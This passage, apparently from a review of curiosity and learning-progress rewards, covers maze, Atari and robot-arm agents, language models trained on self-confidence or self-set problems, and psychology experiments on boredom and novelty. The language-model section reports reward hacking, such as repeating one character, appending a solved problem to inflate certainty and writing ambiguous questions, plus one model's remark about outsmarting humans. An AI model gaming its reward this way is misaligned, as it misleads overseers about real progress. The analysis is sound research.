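where c is a positive constant, equal to half the number of observations in the Gaussian case. They also prove that the reward is zero when the information gain is zero, and that the converse holds under an extra condition.

They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality doesn't establish that. With 100 observations, for example, c is 50. Suppose two agents are each considering two models. The first is already 99% sure of the better model, and the other model's squared error is 7.4 times as large, so the agent gains only 0.01 nats. The second is undecided between models whose errors differ by 2%, and it gains 0.11 nats. Under the definition in the proof, the first agent's reward is 0.02 and the second's is 0.01, so the agent that gains less information gets the larger reward.

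The proof also averages the earlier error over all the models that the agent thought possible, whereas the program averages one earlier network's errors over recent observations. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily say what happens without Gaussian noise. The theory makes the reward plausible, but the main evidence for it is experimental.

### Results with and without noise

The first experiment used the MNIST handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 was always followed by the same picture, and a picture of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward was similar for both and vanished after about 150 training steps. The reward of Mavor-Parker and colleagues' noise-subtracting agent took about 400 steps to vanish and was higher for the random digits until then. A method that rewards distance from states seen earlier in the episode never stopped giving more reward for the random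 digits. The experiment measured only rewards, not an agent's behaviour, but it supports the claim that LPM wastes less time on noise.

Hou and colleagues tested exploration methods in a 3D maze with 2,176 states under three conditions: no noise, a wall of flickering pixels, and a random photograph that replaced the agent's view when it stood idle. LPM visited the most states in both noisy conditions, 1,434 with the wall and 1,340 with the photographs. Without noise, the distance-based method visited the most, 1,276. LPM averaged 1,347.6 across the three conditions, which implies that it visited about 1,269 without noise, almost as many.

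The pattern is clearer in *MountainCar*, where the agent drives a car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and filled its observation with random numbers. For some of the agents, the table gives the percentage of possible positions and speeds that each reached, averaged over five runs.

| Source of reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
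| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Error in predicting ICM's features | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Error minus expected noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least. Without noise, however, four of the seven methods in the full comparison explored more than LPM, so there is little reason to choose it for this task if the environment is known to contain no noisy television. In the noisy version, LPM's lead over the ensemble was small compared with the spread between runs, which was 14.6 points for LPM.

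On Atari games, LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons, and adding a source of random photographs changed its scores by less than 5%. The method that scored highest on the ordinary version of *Space Invaders* scored zero when the photographs were added. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million.

### Looking inside the model

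Every method so far measures progress by the model's errors. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, argue that errors can be a poor guide. A neural network's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) sometimes stays flat for a long time and then drops abruptly, and sometimes rises before a lasting improvement. A reward for falling loss is zero while the loss is flat and negative while it rises, so an agent that follows this reward might leave just before the model improves.

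Their alternative, Gradient-Momentum Coupling (GMC), looks at the network's parameters. Each observation produces a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change each parameter to reduce the error on that observation. Momentum is a running average of recent gradients. If successive observations push a parameter by +1, +1, +1 and +1, the average is 1. If they push it by +1, −1, +1 and −1, as static tends to, the average is 0. For each parameter, GMC computes

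| gradient × momentum | / scale

and adds up the results. The scale, based on the usual size of the gradients, stops a few parameters from dominating. An observation scores highly if it affects parameters that are already moving steadily. The vertical bars mean that it scores equally well for pushing a parameter back, because Blad and colleagues did not want to favour observations that merely confirm the current direction.

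Their first tests involved little more than choosing what to study. At each step a program picked one of four groups of images, which contained one, two, three and four classes, and a classifier tried to predict the label of an image from that group. In the curriculum test, each image kept one arbitrary label from its group, which the classifier could memorise. In the noise test, the label changed at random each time, which made 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% of the labels unpredictable in the four groups. The table gives the total loss over training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, relative to picking groups at random. Lower is better.

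| Source of reward | Curriculum test | Noise test |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| Size of the gradient, without momentum | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Change in loss | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| GMC | 1.01 | 0.99 |

The program that followed its losses spent far too long on the noisiest group. GMC divided its time almost evenly among the groups, so it wasn't drawn to the noise, but it didn't learn to avoid it either. Once it had mastered the noiseless group, it leaned slightly towards the noisy ones, because their gradients never vanish. In the curriculum test, GMC started with the groups whose loss was falling fastest and left the slow ones for later. This order is sensible, but here it did no better than choosing at random.

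GMC helped much more in a maze. In MiniGrid's MultiRoom tasks, the agent must open a series of doors to reach a goal, and it sees only a small area in front of it. When it turns, it sees things that were outside its previous view, so its forward model can't predict them however long it trains. The ICM filter makes this worse by keeping whatever helps to identify a turn, including the layout that comes into view. With six rooms, the ICM agent spent the great majority of its steps turning and did hardly better than an agent with no curiosity. An agent that used GMC instead of ICM's prediction error, but was otherwise the same, still solved the task. These results come from 50 runs per maze, with no source of noise added to the mazes.

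As Blad and colleagues acknowledge, none of this tests the argument about plateaus. In the controlled tests, GMC chose the groups in the same order as the reward for change in loss, so the two measures never differed in the way the argument requires. GMC also may not keep an agent on a plateau, since it postpones anything whose gradients do not yet point in a consistent direction. Steady movement of the parameters may reflect only memorising. In 1991 Schmidhuber suggested that an agent might predict changes in its model's weights instead of changes in its errors. It is still unknown whether this finds breakthroughs that do not show up in the errors.

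### Returning to what the agent is forgetting

Neural networks often lose an old skill while they practise a new one. A signed measure of progress gives the fading skill a negative value, so the agent avoids that skill just when it needs to practise it. Many systems therefore use absolute learning progress, where a fall in performance counts as much as a rise. *Intrinsic Motivation and Episodic Memories for Robot Exploration of High-Dimensional Sensory Spaces* (2020), for example, describes a robot that favours goals whose prediction error has changed a lot, in either direction. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, lists several systems that apply the idea to task success instead of prediction accuracy.

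The best-documented case is the simulated robot arm of Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*. It practises reaching, pushing a cube, picking one up and stacking. In a tenth of its episodes the arm tests itself on a random skill, and it estimates progress by

progress = success rate in the latest tests − success rate in the same number of tests before them

It then chooses what to practise with a probability proportional to the absolute value of this number, and sometimes picks at random to keep its estimates up to date.

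In one run, the arm's success at picking up the cube collapsed after about 80,000 episodes for no obvious reason. The drop raised its absolute progress, so it practised the skill more and recovered. This was only one run, and Colas and colleagues could not trigger forgetting at will, so they tested recovery by shifting the arm's perception of one cube. Arms that used absolute progress regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for arms that chose tasks at random. The advantage over random choice also grew when the researchers added impossible tasks, such as pushing cubes that were out of reach.

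The absolute value creates a weakness that those impossible tasks probably did not expose. Suppose one "skill" is guessing coin tosses, and the arm estimates its success rate from 50 tests at a time. The true rate never changes, but two estimates will differ by about 8 percentage points on average. These differences would average out to zero if their signs were kept, but their absolute values look like steady progress. If the arm has mastered everything else, nearly all its deliberate practice goes to the coin. Success at the out-of-reach tasks was presumably close to zero every time, which leaves little chance variation to mistake for progress.

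Other agents can also make learning progress harder to estimate. In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), two agents' measurements of their own absolute progress were unreliable because each agent's success depended partly on what the other had learned.

### Has any agent forgotten on purpose?

An agent rewarded for the size of any change in its prediction error, whether up or down, gets the most reward by raising and lowering the error endlessly, as calculated earlier. It could do this by repeatedly letting a skill lapse and relearning it. No published experiment seems to have shown an agent doing so deliberately.

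That is weak evidence that agents wouldn't do it, because the systems in use give them little opportunity. In CURIOUS, the absolute value of learning progress decides what the arm practises, but the arm is rewarded for reaching its goals, so it gains nothing by getting worse. The part that chooses skills uses only recent progress and doesn't plan. The IAC robot did receive progress as a reward, but getting worse counted as negative progress. It also considered only the next step and had a separate predictor for each region, partly to prevent forgetting.

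Forgetting can still create rewards without any planning by the agent. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) reports that RND's reward at the agent's starting point kept rising during training, even though the agent saw that place repeatedly. The predictor had forgotten what it had learned, so a familiar place became rewarding again. The paper's remedy is to give different parts of the environment their own curiosity modules and recall each one when the agent returns.

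CURIOUS could fall into a similar loop if its single network could retain only one of two skills, like the agent that could remember only one of two songs. Colas and colleagues warn that a single network may keep forgetting as the number of skills grows.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proves that exact Bayesian updating does not forget, so an ideal seeker of information gain cannot be rewarded twice for the same information. It also notes that neural networks can forget even when the kind of data they learn from never changes. An agent built from them could therefore be rewarded again for relearning what it forgot.

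A proper test would reward the agent directly for absolute progress, let it plan far enough ahead to benefit from relearning, and give it a network small enough to forget. An otherwise identical agent rewarded for signed progress would show how much forgetting happens anyway. If the first agent let mastered skills decay through neglect more often than the second, it would be creating errors to earn reward.

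## Language models rewarded for confidence or for problems they set themselves

The agents in the last three sections acted in mazes, games and simulated rooms. Since 2025, researchers have also trained language models on rewards that the models compute from their own predictions, and some of the results look much like the dark-room or noisy-television problem.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, the model usually gets a reward when its final answer matches a known correct one. Somebody has to supply those correct answers, so several groups have tried rewarding the model's own confidence instead. Others have also let models write the problems.

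### Rewarding confidence

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, train a model to lower the entropy of its own predictions. Their method, RENT, gives an answer of T tokens the reward

reward = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

where pₜ(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v at step t. This is minus the average entropy. The model draws its tokens from these same probabilities, so the entropy at each step equals the surprisal it should expect from its own next token. RENT is therefore a surprisal minimiser that writes its own observations. One of its designers, Deepak Pathak, also designed the ICM curiosity module, and the paper remarks that exploration methods mostly maximise entropy while RENT does the opposite.

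The reward improves scores in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B, one of six models tested, went from 76.2% to 82.3% on 500 competition problems and from 11.0% to 27.0% on a harder competition, the 2024 AIME. Some of the improvement could come from learning to present answers in the required format, so the researchers also tried rewarding correct formatting alone. With that reward, the same model scored 77.4% and 15.6%.

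The gains are less impressive on problems the models had not trained on. On four of the five problem sets, the models were trained and tested on the same questions (without seeing the answers), because the aim was a model that adapts to the problems it is given. Only GSM8K, a set of school word problems, had separate test questions. On those, RENT beat the formatting reward for three of the six models, and by a wide margin for only one. Random rewards also raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score over the five sets from 50.2% to 52.8%, about a third of RENT's improvement.

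Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty:

self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ D(U ‖ pₜ)

U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the score is high when the model's probabilities are far from even. Self-certainty mainly rewards a model for ruling tokens out, even if the remaining tokens are equally likely, so it can rise even as entropy rises. Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens. If the model gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, its entropy is 0.17 nats and its self-certainty is 2.08. If it instead splits nearly all the probability equally between two tokens and gives the other two 1 in 100,000 each, its entropy rises to 0.69 and its self-certainty to 4.72.

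Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems with this reward alone. The table gives the percentage Qwen2.5-3B got correct before training, after training with correct answers, and after training with self-certainty.

| | Competition mathematics | School word problems | Writing programs | Predicting a program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
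| Correct answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Self-certainty did nearly as well as correct answers on mathematics and better on code, which neither version had practised.

Friston's reply to the dark-room objection helps to explain why this works. A surprisal minimiser's behaviour depends on the expectations it starts with, and these models start with expectations learned from a lot of human writing. Their confident answers are more often right than their unconfident ones. Zhao, Kang and colleagues say that the method assumes such knowledge. When they applied it to a Llama model that could not yet follow the format of the questions, the model's accuracy stayed near zero.

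### The same character for ever

The entropy reward still has a dark room, because a model that is certain to repeat one character has zero entropy at every step, which is the best possible score. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues rewarded the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B for low entropy, it reached this state after a few updates and wrote the same character whatever the question. The model already tended to repeat itself before training, and the reward made this worse. The larger Qwen2.5-3B first improved about as much as it did with the self-certainty reward, then steadily declined.

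Another experiment rewarded a model with the log-probability of its whole answer, which falls with every extra token. Ten tokens at −0.5 each score −5, while a careful argument of 200 tokens at −0.1 each scores −20. The model's answers quickly became very short and its accuracy collapsed, for the same reason that the surprise-minimising *Tetris* agent lost its games on purpose. Dividing the reward by the answer's length removed this incentive but created another, because a long stretch of predictable text improves the average. The answers then grew too long and performance fell.

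Self-certainty has the same optimum in theory, since it rises without limit as the probabilities of all but one token approach zero. Two features of the training seem to keep the model away from it. One is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Removing the penalty made little difference to mathematics, but the model in the table then wrote correct programs 8.1% of the time instead of 15.3%.

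The other is that training uses the score only to compare answers. The model writes seven answers to each question, and the procedure makes those with above-average scores more likely. It treats each score as fixed and does not adjust the probabilities directly to raise it. When the researchers did adjust them directly, accuracy rose for a while and then the model collapsed. It had become more confident without becoming more accurate, the same shortcut described earlier for agents that can set their own precision.

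### A problem it had already solved

The best-known failure of this kind occurred when Zhao, Kang and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model to score answers. Normally the model in training scores its own answers, so the scorer changes as the model learns. With the frozen scorer, after about 100 updates, the model in training began to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answers. The answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed.

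The exploit works because self-certainty is an average over tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 200-token response averages 10. Adding 300 tokens of easy, familiar text that average 15 raises the score to 13 without changing the final answer.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues conclude that a scorer that learns along with the model "prevents such reward hacking". Their comparison supports this for one model in one setting, but another of their experiments counts against it. The larger Qwen2.5-7B already tended to solve the problem it was given and then go on to an unrelated one, and training with a scorer that learned made this tendency stronger. The researchers stopped it with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more sampled answers per question. It is unclear from the formula why a changing scorer should help, because a solved problem is also easy for the current model to predict.

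A related failure appears when the training questions are incomplete. The model may become more confident writing its own problems than answering an unanswerable question. Zhao, Kang and colleagues report that this usually does little damage and that models recover on cleaner data.

### One model sets the problems

When one part of a system creates problems and another part solves them, the two parts produce errors together. Whether the system learns anything depends on how it rewards the part that creates the problems.

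An influential answer comes from work on simulated agents. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, a paper from 2020, introduced a method called PAIRED, in which an adversary designs environments for two other agents, the protagonist and the antagonist. The adversary's reward is the protagonist's regret, estimated as

regret = antagonist's payoff − protagonist's payoff

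Both agents fail in an impossible maze and succeed in a trivial one, so the regret is zero in both cases. The adversary is rewarded only for environments that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot yet. Both agents are equally lucky in the long run, so environments decided by luck also give zero regret on average, which protects the adversary from the noisy television problem.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero* (a different group from the one that studied self-certainty), use a single language model for both roles. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. As solver, it sees two of the three and has to work out the one that is missing. The interpreter checks its answer. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, and the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over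 several attempts:

proposer's reward = 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise 1 − success rate

The solver learns nothing from tasks it always gets right, and tasks it never gets right give it no successful attempts to learn from. Rewarding the proposer for tasks the solver always fails would also encourage it to write impossible ones. The reward is a proxy for learning progress, but it measures the solver's current errors, not whether they later fall.

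Zhao, Wu and colleagues write that moderately difficult tasks earn the most, but the formula gives harder ones more. With eight attempts, a task the solver gets right once earns 0.875, and one it gets right four times earns 0.5. Very hard tasks usually earn nothing because the solver never succeeds. The expected reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the chance of success on each attempt, and it is highest when p is about 26%.

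A solver choosing blindly among four possible outputs also succeeds 25% of the time. A program that returns one of four unpredictable values would therefore keep earning the proposer almost the maximum reward, although the solver could learn nothing from it. *Absolute Zero* largely blocks this by accepting only programs that give the same output when run twice. But a deterministic program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver has to guess, like Schmidhuber's key machine, would still pass this test.

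Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe more ordinary failures. When they required some new programs to build on earlier ones, the proposer often returned the earlier program's result unchanged, which met the requirement without making the task harder. Some programs contained variables that gave away information about the answer. Removing those variables lowered performance, so the researchers left them in, reasoning that the solver might still learn by working towards an answer it had seen. A Llama model trained in the same way also wrote, while planning a difficult program, that its aim was to outsmart machines and "less intelligent humans". It had been told to write a puzzle that would challenge a test subject, so it may have been exaggerating its assignment, but the researchers treated the statement as a warning.

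The system raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average score on standard code and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. But the proposer's reward contributed little. In an experiment on a similar model, the average was 39.8% before training, 45.4% when only the solver was trained, and 46.8% when the proposer was trained too. About four fifths of the gain therefore did not depend on rewarding the proposer.

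### Questions without answers

*R-Zero* (2025) extends the idea to mathematics questions in ordinary language, where no interpreter can check the answer. A challenger writes questions, a solver answers each one several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The challenger's reward depends on the share of attempts that gave this answer:

challenger's reward = 1 − 2 × |share − ½|

The table compares the two rewards without any penalties. For *Absolute Zero*, the percentage is the solver's success rate, and for *R-Zero* it is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer.

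| | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* (average, eight attempts) | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| *R-Zero* | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |

A difficult question can split the solver's answers evenly, but so can a question with a missing condition that allows two readings. The model that sets the questions gets the same reward for both. The solver is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer, which is a kind of confidence, so it can learn to answer a meaningless question consistently without learning any mathematics.

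*R-Zero* reports gains of 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning for Qwen3-4B-Base. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran the process for longer. On their seven mathematics tests, the same model's average score rose from 46.17 to 49.10 after three rounds and then declined. After ten rounds it was 11.57 points lower than before training.

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judge 200 questions from each of the first five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. *R-Zero* trains the solver only on questions where the solver's own answers agree neither very often nor very rarely, and this filter lowered the valid share in the fifth round further, to 27.64%. To test whether the invalid questions did harm, they trained one solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with those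 507 repaired. The first solver scored 46.54, almost no improvement on the untrained model, and the second scored 49.91.

Li and colleagues blame the filter and the lack of a validity check. They do not show that the challenger learned to write invalid questions because such questions earned high rewards, although nothing in the reward discouraged this. Either way, the solver spent more and more of its training on uncertainty that mathematics could not remove, so this is the closest of these cases to a noisy television.

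The challenger's questions were also repetitive, with three types making up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. *R-Zero* has a repetition penalty equal to the size of a group of similar questions divided by the size of the batch. But it groups questions by wording, which split the most common type into 22 groups. If 66 questions in a batch of 200 were of one type, the penalty would be 0.33 for a single group but only 0.015 for each of 22 equal groups.

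Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to reject invalid questions, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol, and rewards the challenger for difficulty only when a question appears valid and new. After ten rounds the model was at its highest score, 5.75 points above where it started. R-Quest therefore relies on some outside judgement, at least at the start. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead rewards questions on which several solvers disagree, much as ensemble methods reward disagreement between networks. This could separate hard questions from one solver's quirks, but several solvers may also disagree because a question is ambiguous.

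Zhao, Wu and colleagues tried a curiosity bonus in *Absolute Zero*. They measured how often each input or output had appeared in the solver's earlier tasks and set the bonus to 1 minus that frequency, so rarer ones got a larger bonus. The bonus made no significant difference. It would also have favoured long random strings, which hardly ever repeat, much as RND kept rewarding new static.

### How far this is reward hacking

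The designers wanted something else in all these cases, so all of them fit the broad definition of reward hacking. The remedy depends on the source of the problem, which differs from case to case.

| Behaviour | What the reward measured | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating one character | Low entropy | The model satisfied the objective literally |
| Stopping almost at once | Total log-probability | The model satisfied the objective literally |
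| Adding a solved problem | Average self-certainty | A proxy came apart from its purpose |
| Ambiguous questions in *R-Zero* | Disagreement between answers | A proxy came apart from its purpose |
| Programming a delusion box | The reward the agent observes | The agent corrupted the signal |

When a model satisfies an objective literally, more accurate measurement does not help, because text made of one character that the model predicts with certainty does have zero entropy. The designer has to change the objective or add to it, as with the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

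Disagreement is a proxy for a hard question, and confidence is a proxy for a right answer. Each is usually a good indicator until training pushes the system towards cases where it isn't. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) addresses this by rewarding confidence when the answer is correct and penalising it when the answer is wrong. This removes the incentive for baseless confidence, but it requires known correct answers, which RENT was designed to do without.

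The boundary between these two kinds of failure is not sharp. Low entropy is a reasonable proxy for correctness in ordinary answers, but a model rewarded for it without other constraints ends up repeating a single character. The added problem was reward hacking but not strictly a degenerate optimum, because endless repetition would presumably have scored even higher.

None of the language models tampered with its own scorer. The frozen copy that scored the added problem worked as the researchers had built it to. The closest case to a corrupted signal is a model trained directly to raise its own certainty, because the same model produces the answer and measures the certainty. Training can raise the measured certainty without changing the answers, and someone watching only the reward could not tell whether the answers had improved.

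## Experiments on empty rooms, random outcomes and learning in people and animals

Psychologists have put people, and sometimes animals, into versions of all three rooms from the earlier example: an empty room, a room of random pictures and a room with something to learn. People bring a lifetime of expectations to the laboratory, so these experiments show how they behave more clearly than which quantity motivates them.

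### Paid to lie still

In 1951, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal began studying what happens to people with almost nothing to see, hear or touch. Paid volunteers lay on a soft bed in a sound-damped cubicle, wearing cardboard gauntlets over their forearms and hands and goggles that let in light but no clear shapes. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, students earned $20 a day, and some still quit after one day. Nobody lasted more than six days, according to *The work of Donald Ewen Cameron*, a history of the harsher experiments that followed.

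Heron (1957), in *The pathology of boredom*, reported impaired thinking, childish emotional reactions, disturbed vision and hallucinations. *Time* described a student who saw a small rocket ship fire at him and felt the pellets hit his arm.

So people do leave a monotonous room, even when they are paid to stay, which fits the dark-room objection. But the hallucinations cast some doubt on its premise that surprisal is lowest where nothing happens. If a brain without input produces odd experiences, an empty room may be surprising even to someone who expects it to be empty.

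Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe (1964) later suspected that experimenters had been suggesting these symptoms to their volunteers. Some studies of sensory deprivation asked volunteers to sign a forbidding legal release or gave them a panic button, and either would suggest that something intolerable might happen. Orne and Scheibe therefore tested the warnings without the deprivation. They left 20 male students alone, one at a time, for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, a sandwich, iced water and the sound of birds and traffic outside. Ten met an experimenter in a white coat, saw a tray labelled "Emergency Tray", signed a release and received a panic button. The other ten were told that they were in a control group. The two groups differed significantly on several of the tests that earlier researchers had used to detect the effects of deprivation.

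This shows that expectations can produce such effects in an ordinary room, but not that they produced all of them at McGill. The Human Resources Research Office's *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (1966), written for the US Army, found that four days in a dark, quiet cubicle changed many aspects of healthy people's behaviour. Daniel, Lovatt and Mason tested 36 people in three settings for *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* (2014). Perceptual distortions rose slightly in a secluded office and further in a place without light or sound. But participants could presumably tell which setting was meant to feel strange, so their expectations may have contributed.

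Orne and Scheibe's criticism weakens the simpler finding, that students walked out, less. A panic button might encourage people to leave, but the McGill students gave up good pay by leaving. New evidence has accumulated slowly because research on sensory deprivation fell sharply from the mid-1970s. *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments* suggests that this decline was partly due to the discovery that the military had heavily funded the research.

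Unlike human volunteers, animals cannot pick up hints from a release form about what to expect in an experiment. Robert Butler (1953) shut rhesus monkeys in an opaque box and found that they would learn which of two coloured doors to push when the only reward was a look outside. Meagher and Mason (2012) found that mink from bare cages were quicker to investigate almost anything new, including things that mink usually avoid, than mink from cages that had things to do in them.

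### Fifteen minutes with a shock button

People may behave rather like the mink. Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014, *Just think*) asked volunteers to sit in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes and entertain themselves with their thoughts. In the best-known of the 11 studies, undergraduates first felt an electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. They then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that would deliver the same shock. Of the 42 who would have paid to avoid it, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once, and one man did so 190 times.

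Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) went back to the data in *Is thinking really aversive?* and disputed Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that most people would rather do something unpleasant than nothing. Most of the 42 participants never pressed the shock button, and only 17% pressed it more than twice. They had rated the shock as only slightly unpleasant, at an average of 4.12 on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral. When asked why they had shocked themselves, 14 of the 18 who did so mentioned curiosity or interest and 4 mentioned boredom.

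Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that every participant had already felt the shock, so little was left to be curious about. They added that people often make up reasons for their behaviour afterwards. In other studies, between 32% and 54% of participants admitted breaking the rules, for example by using their phones.

In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) tested the two explanations against each other. They adjusted the shock for each person until it was slightly painful, then increased it by 30%. If people press the button to escape their thoughts, they should choose the mildest distraction available.

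| Experiment | What people could do | People | Gave themselves a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a mild, familiar, strong or random shock | 70 | 89% |
| 2 | The same, after trying every button once | 59 | 80% |
| 3 | Choose a mild, familiar or strong shock, or a button that did nothing | 34 | 88% |
| 4 | Press one shock button, with pleasant, unpleasant or no topics to think about | 91 | 59% |

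Even when one button did nothing, most people also used the buttons that hurt, and giving them pleasant topics to think about made no significant difference. Eder and colleagues favour curiosity as the explanation. They also cite the drop from 89% to 80% after people had tried every button, but this is weak support. Their test seems to treat the 89% as an exact figure rather than an estimate from 70 people. An ordinary comparison of the two samples gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.08.

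The timing of the button presses is more persuasive. In the two experiments that recorded it, people pressed most often in the first few minutes and less and less after that. Boredom should grow during a quarter of an hour in a bare room, but curiosity about a shock should fade once a person has felt a few. The decline therefore looks like the effect of a shrinking reward for information gain. This does not describe everyone, since one person in the second experiment pressed the buttons 605 times.

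Orne and Scheibe's worry about panic buttons applies here too. Putting a row of labelled buttons in front of someone with nothing to do comes close to asking them to press one, whatever the instructions say about free choice. The studies show that many people will briefly prefer mild pain to an uneventful room, but they don't show how long anyone would stay in the room if nobody had asked them to.

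### Choosing not to know

An agent rewarded for information gain would never turn down free information, but people sometimes pay to avoid it. Ganguly and Tasoff (2017), in *Fantasy and Dread*, let people pay to avoid being tested for either of two types of herpes virus. Participants were three times as likely to avoid the test for the more feared type. In another experiment, people could learn a lottery result now or later and had no way to use the information. The larger the prize, the more likely they were to pay to find out early.

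In *Cassandra's Regret*, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017) asked representative samples in Germany and Spain whether they would want to know about future events. For misfortunes, 85% to 90% said they would not, and for happy events, 40% to 70% preferred not to know. Only 1% consistently wanted to know. The questions were hypothetical, so the herpes test is better evidence, but the two results point in the same direction.

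Information gain does not depend on whether news is good or bad, so it cannot explain why people pay to avoid news they dread but pay to get news they hope for. Minimising surprisal better explains the avoidance. If a person's model firmly predicts good health, a bad test result would be a large error, and refusing the test avoids it. Refusing a test is milder than using Ring and Orseau's delusion box, because the person sees nothing false and remains uncertain.

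Monkeys also want information that they cannot use. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let monkeys choose whether to see a symbol that indicated, a few seconds in advance, how much water they would get. The monkeys preferred to see it, although seeing it did not change the amount.

### Fifty random pictures

The best test of the noisy television in people is an experiment in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). A participant saw a picture on a screen with three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk led to another picture. The maze had 61 pictures, including three goals.

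- Six pictures formed a path. At each one, one disk led a step closer to the goals and another led to a trap.
- Two pictures were traps, from which one disk led back to the start of the path.
- Fifty pictures were random. The fourth picture on the path had a disk that led to one of them by chance. Once there, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to another random picture.

The researchers told participants that the goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to reach a goal five times. They did not say that the last step on the path would almost always lead to the same goal. The chance of reaching either of the others was about one in a hundred million. The 57 people in the analysis formed three groups: 21 kept finding the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal.

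In the first round, nobody knew where any goal was. Between the first and second halves of that round, the share of time people spent in the traps fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share in the random part rose by about the same amount. They had no sign of progress to guide them, so something else led them away from the traps and towards the random pictures.

From the second round on, everyone had a choice between going straight back to the known goal and looking for a better one. The less the known goal was worth, the longer people searched and the more of their time they spent among the random pictures. The correlations with the goal's value were about −0.49 and −0.54. The 2-franc group did not search any less in the fifth round than in the second, although the evidence for a flat trend is only moderate. (The Bayes factor was 3.7, which means that the data fit "no trend" 3.7 times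 better than "some trend".)

Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that it made sense for the 2-franc group to keep looking. Finding the 4-franc goal at the start of the second round would have been worth up to 8 extra francs over the remaining four rounds, and clicking took only time. But they argue that the group explored the random part too much. That may be a little harsh, because the random pictures had 150 of the 174 disks in the maze, and as far as participants knew, an undiscovered goal could have been behind any of them.

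The 4-franc group already had the best prize, so they had no more money to gain by searching, yet some of them still spent time in the random part. This is the clearest sign in the experiment that people visit random places for something other than money. But clicks were free, so a person who wasn't in a hurry lost very little by wandering.

The random pictures may have trapped people more strongly than the published figures suggest. The researchers began with 63 people and removed six. Two had not finished, and the other four took more than three times their group's average number of actions after the first round, which the researchers treated as a sign of inattention. Three of those four were in the 4-franc group. All four may have been clicking idly, but people thoroughly trapped by the random pictures could also take that many actions.

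Confusion does not explain the results. Afterwards the researchers gave participants some of the pictures on paper and asked them to draw the connections between them. Thirty of the 57 drew the whole path correctly. The sheet also included one of the 50 random pictures, and 28% linked it to the right place on the path. Half of those people had never seen that transition, so they had worked out that the disk could lead to any picture of that kind.

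### Why novelty fitted best

The researchers then used the types of learning agent described in earlier sections to test which reward best predicted each click. They compared novelty (how rarely a picture has come up), surprise (how unexpected it was after the last click) and information gain, along with a model that had no intrinsic reward. Novelty fitted best in all three groups, and information gain came second. In the fifth round, the novelty model predicted more than 60% of clicks, compared with 33% for guessing.

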